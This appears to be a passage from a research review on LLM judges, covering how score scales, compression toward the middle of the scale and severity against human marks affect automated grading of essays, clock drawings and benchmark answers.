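Rankings were much more stable. When GPT-5-mini graded eight models' answers to MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems) and Arena-Hard, the models ranked in the same order on all six scales tested, even though the 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the Arena-Hard averages by 9.8 points. The drop was 7.2 points for the best model and 12.3 for the worst, so adding a constant to every score would not have corrected it. These rankings compare averages over 500 answers per benchmark, so they don't show that individual essays would keep their order.

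Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges on science and mathematics questions, using the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points between the two scales was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini and 94.0% for the older Llama-3.1-70B. Stronger judges were usually more stable, although the 8B version of Qwen3 was more stable than the 32B version. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers on Arena-Hard, switching the instructions from English to Korean raised the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 28.8% to 53.8%.

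### A maximum that the judge rarely gives

Kim and colleagues then varied the scale's width and endpoints separately, this time comparing each score with the one on a 0–100 scale. Widening the scale from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–4.74 lowered the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 16.0% to 9.8%. Widening it further to 0.74–15.74 made almost no difference.

The endpoints could matter far more. On three scales that were one point wide and had whole-number ends (1–2, 3–4 and 6–7), between 14.2% and 16.0% of scores moved. On the 3.7–4.7 scale, 59.2% did, and on the 6.2–7.2 scale, 81.5%. The judge's most frequent scores show why:

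| Scale | Most frequent score | Share of answers | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 6–7 | 7 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the judge usually stopped at 7.0, which is 0.8 of the way up the scale and normalizes to 80. The same 7 on the 6–7 scale normalizes to 100. The loss is this large because the scale spans only one point. On a scale from 0.2 to 7.2, stopping 0.2 below the maximum would lower the normalized score by only about 3 points.

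A preference for round numbers would explain the 7.0 but not the 4.6. Awkward endpoints don't always cause trouble. On the scales 2.11–2.85 and 3.33–4.07, the judge's most frequent score was the exact maximum, and only 14.5% and 12.4% of scores moved. So it is hard to tell from the endpoints alone which scales will fail, but counting how often the judge gives the maximum can reveal the problem.

### Telling the judge when to give the maximum

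Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they listed every allowed score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. In the second, they told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and something in between to a partially correct one. For the 6.2–7.2 scale, the table gives the share of scores that differed by more than 10 normalized points from those on the 0–5 scale. The last column shows how often the judge gave the maximum after the second change.

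| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of scores | Maximum explained | Answers given the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 95.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% | 70.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% | 65.7% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% | 37.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 24.2% |

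Explaining the maximum score almost solved the problem on MATH-500 but helped much less on Arena-Hard, probably because "fully correct" has a clear meaning for a mathematics problem, while hardly any reply to an open-ended request is plainly perfect. For open-ended requests, the prompt would have to describe in more detail what earns the top score.

The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy, because it uses the judge's own scores on the 0–5 scale as the standard, not human marks. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 78.9% of answers on that scale. If that was too generous, the new instruction made the judge consistently too generous.

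### The same five levels with different numbers

Renumbering a five-level scale from 1–5 to 2–6 should not affect the grading. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested this with small open models that rated the coherence of news summaries. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings for four versions of the scale.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
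|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

Fujinuma calls this sensitivity score-range bias. It affects how well the judge orders the texts, whereas Kim and colleagues found changes in the average score. A bias towards particular numbers is a plausible cause. Qwen2.5-7B was biased towards 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle score, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the lowest. The numbers a model is biased towards can also change with the range. When Asato and colleagues asked for random numbers, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B were biased towards different numbers on a 1–5 scale than on scales that began at 0.

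Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family to cancel the shared preference. For each possible score $y$, it computes

$$\log p_{\text{judge}}(y) - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}(y)$$

and picks the score with the highest result. A number that both models favour loses some of its advantage, and $\lambda$ sets how much. Averaged over the four ranges, the correlation rose from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama did slightly worse on 0–4 and 3–7, the two ranges where it had been most accurate. The method also needs the probabilities from both models, which many commercial services don't provide.

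### Agreement with people on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a short scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B.

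Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two sets of scores, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{M_I - M_E}{M_I + M_E + \frac{2}{n}(M_R - M_E)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $M_I$ measures the variation between items, $M_R$ the gap between the two sets' averages, and $M_E$ the remaining disagreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one set of scores is higher or more compressed than the other. Judges A and B from the first section both have a correlation of 1 with the human marks, but their ICCs are 0.53 and 0.83.

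| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six tasks, but its lead over 0–100 is small for a test with 150 items. For comparison, changing only the temperature made Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale vary between 0.704 and 0.784. The best scale also depended on the model. GPT-4o agreed slightly more with the students on 0–5 than on 0–100 (0.816 against 0.810), while Mistral did better on 0–100 (0.643 against 0.596).

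The students and the models could use fractions on every scale, so the study doesn't show that coarse scores are better. A 0–5 scale with one decimal place offers 51 values, more than any judge in Gondara and colleagues' study used on 0–100. The students changed scales whenever the models did, so a change in agreement may come from either group's scoring.

Sato and colleagues kept the human scores fixed and changed only the range in the judge's prompt. No range was best for all four of their small models. On English grammar corrections, the correlations with human scores were:

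| Model | 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

All four models' scores clustered least on the 1–5 scale, as measured by kurtosis, but Qwen2 was most accurate on the 0–9 scale. On English–German translations, Gemma did best on the 1–100 scale, although its correlation was only 0.14.

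### Choosing a scale

Gondara and colleagues got better results with a 0–100 scale than with 1–5, while Li and colleagues got better results with 0–5 than with 0–100. Gondara and colleagues tested how well a judge picks the best of a few replies, which gives an advantage to a scale with fewer ties. Li and colleagues instead tested how closely the scores match people's, and their use of fractions removed most of the 0–5 scale's disadvantage with ties. Neither study compared whole numbers with fractions on the same range, so a 0–5 scale with decimals is a promising but unproven compromise.

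The choice of scale may matter less than the differences in scores suggest. Gondara and colleagues used each scoring format to select training data for a small model and detected no difference between the resulting models, though their test could have missed a modest one.

A scale of 0–5 or 1–5 is a sensible starting point when scores should match human marks, while 0–100 leaves fewer ties between similar pieces of work. Narrow scales and unusual endpoints have no advantage in any of these studies. Whatever the scale, the prompt should define what earns the maximum, and the user should try at least two scales on human-marked work from the same task. Kim and colleagues' main prompt did not describe the score levels, so the choice of scale may matter less with a detailed rubric, but they leave that question open.

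Changing the scale means checking any pass mark again. Pass marks of 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 are both 80%, but they may pass different sets of essays.

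## Scores pulled toward the middle

LLM judges often give weak work too many marks and strong work too few. Three studies from 2026 found this pattern in every model they tested, on psychology essays, bioscience essays and drawings of clocks. But errors in the human marks can produce the same pattern even when the judge is right, so the real effect is probably smaller than in the raw figures.

### How large the errors are

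The largest of the studies is OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, which a Cambridge-led team published in May 2026. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with the full analysis. The team collected 761 psychology assignments, each with an official mark out of 100, that 125 students had submitted for their degrees at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same assignments in March 2026. The team used 153 of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and kept the other 608 for the test.

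When the human mark rose by 10 points, the model's mark rose by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The slopes were 0.25 for GPT-5.4, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.30 for Claude. The models' marks were also less spread out. Depending on the model and university, their standard deviation was between 0.46 and 0.83 times the human one. The models agreed best with people on assignments in the low 60s:

| Human mark | Average error (model minus human) |
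|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

Random variation between runs doesn't explain these errors. Each model marked 165 of the assignments five times, and its marks for a given assignment barely changed.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (August 2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a much lower slope: GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant gave only 0.038 points more for each extra point from the human marker. The study used 50 first-year bioscience essays, chosen from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and the models applied the same rubric under four prompting methods. An essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the models, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. That one-point gap is smaller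 than the typical variation of about two points in GPT-5.1's overall mark when it marked the same essay again.

This barely showed in the average marks. The human average was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 points below it to 7.3 above, depending on the model and the prompting method. For individual essays, the models' marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above. The slope of 0.038 comes from a statistical model that pools marks for separate criteria. One person's mark for a single criterion is probably noisier than a total, and that noise would lower the slope.

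The third study, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, used a much shorter scale. In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate) to screen for cognitive impairment. The researchers used 597 drawings by older Americans, about 100 at each score. Of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, GPT-5 scored 57 as 1. Of the 100 that people scored 5, GPT-5 scored 60 as 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3 as 5. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4 Sonnet also had larger average errors than GPT-5.

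By themselves, errors at the ends of the scale are weak evidence of a pull toward the middle, because a judge can't score below 0 or above 5. But the researchers also trained a conventional image-recognition model on thousands of human-scored clocks and tested it on the same 597 drawings. The scale limits and the mistakes in the human scores were the same for both models, yet only 25.6% of the conventional model's scores erred toward the middle, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. So GPT-5 does have an extra pull toward the middle, but it is modest, since the two models' slopes differed by only 0.05.

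### What rubrics, warnings and examples changed

Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts with each model. Each prompt contained no rubric, a short list of grade boundaries or the university's full rubric. Some prompts also gave the expected marks, based on the share of earlier assignments in each degree band. Some of these also included a warning that language models tend to squeeze marks into the middle and an instruction to use the full scale where the evidence justified it. The procedure also varied, with the model either marking directly, considering each criterion first, or choosing a degree band and then a mark within it.

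The table shows how each addition changed the average size of the error, in marks out of 100. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Addition to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | +0.06 | +1.26 | +0.02 |
| Expected marks | −0.46 | −0.48 | +0.01 |
| Warning, on top of expected marks | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.04 |

The full rubric helped none of the models and made Gemini clearly worse. The expected marks helped Claude and Gemini a little, but made GPT-5.4 harsher by 0.9 points without making it more accurate. The warning made Claude slightly worse and had no clear effect on the accuracy of the other two.

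These figures measure error, which can fall even as compression increases. A judge told that most assignments get a mark in the 60s can reduce its errors by giving more marks in the 60s. For the main test, the researchers chose the prompts with the smallest squared errors, and all three chosen prompts included the expected marks. The slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 may therefore be lower than an ordinary prompt would produce.

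Kay and colleagues found that the spread of marks from GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 came closest to the human spread when the chat contained only the rubric and one essay. Averaged over the criteria, the models' standard deviations were 2.9 and 3.5 points below the human one. When the models marked the essays one after another in the same chat, the shortfall grew to 5.3 and 5.8 points. Adding human marks to the chat, with or without the marker's comments, left a shortfall of 4.0 to 4.7 points, so the human marks may have offset part of the narrowing from marking in sequence.

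Examples helped more with the clocks. When the prompt included 30 scored drawings, five for each score, GPT-5 correctly gave a 5 to 52% of the best drawings instead of 22%. For the worst drawings, the share that correctly got a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also removed all the clinical terms from the prompt to test whether the medical setting was making GPT-5 cautious. GPT-5 then gave a 5 to 5% of the best drawings, so the clinical wording had been helping.

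*MADRAG* (2026) tested retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. On essays where at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score for some trait, ordinary LLM judges missed by more than 1.5 points on average. A system that combined retrieval with a debate between several models missed by about 1.0. Retrieval alone reduced the pull toward the middle much more than debate alone did.

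A warning to use the whole scale may have failed because it doesn't help the judge recognise very good or very bad work, whereas examples and retrieved material can.

### How an unsure grader shrinks its marks

Marking toward the average can be a sensible response to weak evidence. Suppose the average essay in a class deserves a 62, and a grader reads one that looks like a 76. The grader knows that its impressions are often wrong. Because more essays are near the average than far above it, an essay that looks like a 76 is more likely to be a weaker one that made a good impression than a stronger one that made a bad impression. Under standard assumptions, the guess with the smallest average squared error is

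$$\text{best guess} = \text{mean} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{apparent mark} - \text{mean})$$

If half of the variation in apparent marks comes from real differences in quality, the reliability is 0.5. The essay that looks like a 76 then gets 62 + 0.5 × 14 = 69, and one that looks like a 50 gets 56. If the reliability were 1, both essays would keep their apparent marks, and if it were 0, every essay would get a 62.

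This shrinkage makes the marks more accurate on average but compresses them. If the apparent marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, shrinkage reduces the typical error (the root of the average squared error) from 7.1 points to 5.0. It also reduces the standard deviation of the marks to 5.0, below the 7.1 of the essays' true quality. Choosing a prompt by its squared error, as Corsi and colleagues did, can therefore favour compression.

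Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, applied the same formula to much simpler judgments. They asked nine models to estimate such things as the ratio of two lines' lengths or the position of a marker on a line. In their version, an estimate is a weighted average of the evidence and a prior expectation:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\tau_x}{\tau_x+\tau_p}\,x + \frac{\tau_p}{\tau_x+\tau_p}\,\mu_p$$

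Here $x$ is the evidence, $\mu_p$ is the expected value, and each $\tau$ is a precision, which is high when the corresponding uncertainty is low. The weight on the evidence corresponds to the reliability in the marking formula. In one of the line-length experiments, Llama 4 Maverick's estimates fitted this formula well and were pulled toward the middle of the range, as people's are in similar experiments.

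Ma and colleagues point out that a pull toward the middle doesn't prove that a model is weighing evidence in this way, because a fixed tendency to give middling answers would produce the same pattern. They therefore also changed the quality of the evidence, for example by blurring the images, and checked whether the models then relied more on their expectations. None of the three marking studies ran a comparable test, such as deleting part of each essay and checking whether the marks moved closer to the average.

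Some of their results do fit the shrinkage explanation. In the OpRaise data, the weighted average of the models' marks was below the human average by 2.5 points at Cambridge, 2.3 at Nottingham and 2.7 at Manchester Metropolitan, even though the human average was about five points higher at Cambridge than at the other two. If the models had been drawn toward one fixed number, with a slope near 0.27, the gap at Cambridge would have been three to four points larger than at the others. The models seem to have been drawn toward a different centre for each university, as the formula predicts for a grader that knows the class average. Their prompts gave them good information about that average by naming the university and stating its expected marks.

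GPT-5's scores for the clock drawings suggest that uncertainty matters at the top of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, but to only 22 of those they had scored 5. A judge that was only reluctant to give 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings, so GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell the two groups apart as the human raters did. The researchers instead take the result as a sign that GPT-5 can recognise a 5 but tends not to give one. Reluctance is a better explanation at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the 97 worst drawings and to only 2 of the drawings that people had scored 1.

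Other results fit the shrinkage explanation less well. A full rubric should make a grader surer of its evidence, but in the OpRaise study it didn't reduce the errors. Corsi and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every mark, and each model gave nearly the same rating whether its mark was close to the human one or far off. That doesn't rule out shrinkage, since a model may be unable to report its own uncertainty.

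Kay and colleagues instead suspect the wording of rubrics, which often separate the top levels only with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced markers learn what their department means by these words, but an LLM judge lacks that experience. In the clock study, the researchers suggest that preference tuning trains models to avoid extreme ratings, as people do. Neither team tested its explanation. Sato and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models gives the second explanation only partial support, because tuning often narrowed the range of scores but drew them toward 8 on a 0-to-9 scale, not toward the middle. A judge may also reward different qualities from those human markers reward, which would lower its slope even if it did not avoid extreme scores.

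### When the errors are in the human marks

Regression to the mean can make even a perfect judge's scores look compressed, and the shrinkage formula gives the size of the effect. If the human marks have an average of 62 and a reliability of 0.5, essays marked 76 are really worth 69 on average, and those marked 50 are worth 56. A perfect judge would therefore look seven points too harsh on the essays marked 76 and six points too generous on those marked 50.

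All three studies have this problem, because each sorted the work by a single human score. The two kinds of shrinkage can also multiply. If a judge shrinks its marks by half and the human marks have a reliability of 0.5, the slope is 0.25, which is about what Corsi and colleagues measured.

Each assignment in the OpRaise data had only one official mark, so the reliability of the human marks could not be measured. But the study cites earlier research on a UK psychology degree, in which first and second markers' marks had correlations between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units. Such a correlation estimates the reliability of the marks. If the human marks in the study were about as reliable, a perfect judge would have a slope between 0.47 and 0.93. The three models' slopes were all lower. Dividing them by these reliabilities suggests that the models' marks rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points for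 each point of true quality. On this estimate, noisy human marks could explain a good deal of the apparent compression, but not all of it.

The spread of the marks needs a similar adjustment. Random errors widen the spread of human marks, so with a reliability of 0.47, a perfect judge's marks would have 0.69 times the human standard deviation. Gemini's ratio at Cambridge was well below that, at 0.46. Claude's at Nottingham was 0.83, so its marks there may not have been compressed. For the bioscience essays, though, the human marks would need an implausibly low reliability of about 0.04 to explain the slope of 0.038.

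Noisy human marks also complicate Corsi and colleagues' conclusion in OpRaise that the models share a bias. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. If a human mark is ten points too high, though, three accurate judges will all seem to have marked too low. The models' errors remained strongly correlated after the researchers adjusted for the human mark, but that adjustment can't separate a shared bias from shared recognition of quality that the human marker missed.

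Sorting the essays by one rater's marks and comparing the judge's marks with a second rater's avoids the problem. The essays the first rater marked 76 would average 69 from the second, so a judge that gave them 65 really would be marking them four points lower than people do.

Sunkavalli ran this check on four sets of English school essays, each with 350 essays, using eleven judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three Amazon Nova models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Two sets showed compression. In both, every judge's marks fell further below the second rater's as the essays got better, by a median of 0.72 points on a scale that spans 5 in one set and 3.28 points out of 12 in the other. A third set showed no such trend. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the trend reversed by a median of 2.04 points out of 25, so the judges separated weak essays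 from strong ones more than people did.

The same judges can therefore compress the marks for one kind of essay and stretch them for another, so users can't assume compression without checking for it on their own task. A general tendency to avoid extreme scores doesn't easily explain this difference.

Sunkavalli's largest figures come from Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1000. Twelve judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human score, so Sunkavalli treats these numbers as upper limits.

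### Where compression changes a decision

Compression does the most harm when a grade boundary is far from the average. UK universities award a First for marks of 70 or more, an upper second for 60 to 69, a lower second for 50 to 59 and a third for 40 to 49. The table shows how good an essay must look to reach each boundary if a judge halves every mark's distance from an average of 62.

| Boundary | Official mark | Apparent mark needed |
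|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 78 |
| Upper second | 60 | 58 |
| Lower second | 50 | 38 |
| Pass | 40 | 18 |

The boundary at 60 hardly moves, but essays worth 70 to 77 no longer get a First, and only those worth less than 18 fail.

The OpRaise results are more extreme. An assignment would need a human mark of about 97 to get a 70 on the straight line that best fits the three models' combined marks, and the highest human mark in the collection was 95. Individual marks scatter around this line, so the models could still award some Firsts, but on average they placed even outstanding work in the 60s. Regression to the mean accounts for part of this.

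OPRAISE counted how often the combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human one. The result was 63% at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. These figures look less impressive beside those for a rule that gives every assignment an upper second:

| University | Combined models | Upper second for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 53% |
| Nottingham | 53% | about 50% |
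| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 36% |

The Nottingham figure for the simple rule comes from the small sample that supplied the expected marks. The models ranked the assignments better than chance at all three universities, which the simple rule can't do. But because the models' marks were compressed, converting them to degree bands lost much of that information.

In the University of Cambridge's May news article, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suggested that agreement differed between universities because of the range of grades, which the article describes as narrowest at Cambridge. The October analysis largely overturns this, since grades were least spread out at Nottingham. Corsi and colleagues calculate that the mix of grades explains only about 0.4 of the 3.1-point difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even among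 assignments with human marks in the 60s, where compression does little harm, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, but the study can't establish which.

Errors at the extremes matter to students who want to know how good a draft is, even without a formal boundary. A student whose essay is worth 50 might hear that it is a comfortable upper second and stop working on it. Kay and colleagues had hoped students could use LLM marks as a benchmark before the real assessment, but they advise against it for this reason. The pattern may be less symmetrical for other kinds of work. In a study they cite of questionnaires designed by student teams, the LLM also raised low marks but agreed more closely with people as quality improved.

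The position of the cut-off also matters for the clock drawings. The study's screening rule treats any score of 3 or below as a sign of possible impairment, so giving a 1 instead of a 0, or a 4 instead of a 5, does not change the outcome, although errors on the clearest cases look serious. The errors that did change the outcome were nearer the middle of the scale. Of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19%, GPT-5.4 55%, Claude 4 Sonnet 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%.

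## When judges mark lower than people, and why

Besides pulling marks toward the middle, many LLM judges mark too low on average. Kundu and Barbosa found in 2024 that LLM essay graders scored below people, and two 2026 studies found the same with newer models. But some judges score higher than people, and a model can be strict with one kind of work and lenient with another.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

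In the audit of August 2026, Sunkavalli had 12 LLM judges mark 2,377 student essays. The 1,400 English essays are the four sets from the last section, which belong to a public collection called ASAP. The other 977 are Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. Each ENEM essay gets five marks of up to 200 points, for a total out of 1,000. Each judge marked every essay three times from the same rubric and returned only scores, without reasoning first. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

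On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge whose average mark was above the human average, by 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, 189 points below the human one. Yet every judge's marks had a similar correlation with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by its correlation would see almost no difference between Llama and Sonnet 4.6.

The table gives each judge's severity as a percentage of the scale, so 18.9% on the Brazilian essays means 189 points. The English figures are averages over the four sets.

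| Judge | Severity, Brazilian essays | Severity, English essays | Correlation, Brazilian essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.9% | 18.4% | 0.53 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 14.8% | 21.9% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.7% | 17.8% | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.7% | 31.4% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 17.2% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.1% | not tested | 0.51 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 6.3% | 16.7% | 0.51 |
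| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.6% | 21.7% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.5% | 16.0% | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.0% | 21.1% | 0.53 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.0% | 19.1% | 0.50 |

The human marks for the Brazilian essays come from websites where students submit practice work, and the collection doesn't record who the markers were. If those markers were generous, an accurate judge would look strict. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human marks, though, because all the judges marked the same essays.

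The human marks for the English essays are more reliable because two trained raters marked each essay. All 11 judges gave lower marks than these raters on all four sets. The judges' average marks also varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two raters' averages, which were almost the same.

Marking this severely changes who passes. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on one English set and treated one trained rater's marks as correct. By that standard, the other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays, while the median LLM judge wrongly failed 66%.

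### Shifts between versions

A new version of a model can be much stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models and found that severity on the Brazilian essays changed in every pair by more than chance would explain. The table shows how much the average mark rose or fell, again as a percentage of the scale. The English figures are the differences between the averages in the table above.

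| Change of model | Brazilian essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | −2.0 |

Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark on the Brazilian essays by 133 points but slightly raised it on the English ones. A school can't assume that a shift someone else measured will have the same size, or even the same direction, on its own essays.

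Quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 with the 133-point drop, but the correlation with human marks rose from 0.51 to 0.53, so correlation alone would not have shown the drop. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while kappa stayed the same.

Changes in the software that runs a model could also affect its marks, so the cause may not always be the model itself. All 12 judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock service. Random variation is a less likely cause, because the average mark moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for the 11 judges that Sunkavalli retested at a temperature of 0.

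### Graded and yes-or-no criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found low marks on much more varied work. In September 2026 they ran three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and compared them with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose among permitted answers and return probabilities instead of text. All five models received the same criteria for 5,003 judgments, in nine samples from seven public collections with human ratings.

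Seven of the samples mainly use graded criteria, with three to five levels. The table shows severity on them, in levels. Rao and Callison-Burch questioned the decision models in more than one format, and these figures are from the one in which the model picks a level from a list.

| Work | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 1.28 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
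| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Whole chatbot conversations (FED) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Answers to Reddit questions (LFQA) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Chat replies based on a fact (Topical-Chat) | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Chat replies in character (PersonaChat) | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

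The three LLM judges and Jev marked below people on every sample except Topical-Chat. This stayed true when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once or used more reasoning, and when Rao and Callison-Burch replaced them with higher-priced models from the same companies. Some of the smaller gaps are weak evidence of severity, because where people gave most replies the top of three levels, nearly any mistake by a judge lowers the mark.

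The judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient than people on the other two samples, which have only yes-or-no criteria. On replies to health questions, Luna marked criteria as met 13.8 percentage points less often than physicians did, while Gemini almost exactly matched the physicians' rate. On chemistry answers, Luna was slightly more generous than the human graders and Gemini was stricter. So a general tendency to mark strictly doesn't explain the low marks on graded criteria.

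### Learner essays and the top two levels

The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters gave each of the 258 essays in the sample a level from 1 to 5 on six criteria: cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. In the human labels, 36.3% of the results were at level 4 or 5, but none of the five main judges (the three LLM judges and two formats of Jev) put more than 4.2% there.

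Part of this gap comes from rounding. Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the two ratings and rounded halves up, so a 3 and a 4 became a 4. They rounded up 46.8% of the labels this way. Only 25.4% of the raters' individual ratings were a 4 or a 5, but that is still about six times the highest share for any of the five judges.

| Judge | Severity, halves rounded up | Severity, no rounding | Severity, halves rounded down | Exact matches, halves rounded up |
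|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 29.8% |
| Jev | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 13.4% |
| Decider | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 47.1% |

All the judges except the Decider are strict under any rounding rule. The Decider no longer looks strict when half scores are rounded down, so we can't be confident that it marked these essays low. In another format, which averages the score levels weighted by their probabilities, the Decider matched the label exactly 51.0% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the other (51.4%).

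The judges also compressed the scale. When the human label, which averaged two ratings, rose by one level, the judges' marks rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels on average. When one human rater's mark rose by one level, the other's rose by 0.50 on average. This comparison understates the judges' compression, because the averaged label is less noisy than a single rater's marks.

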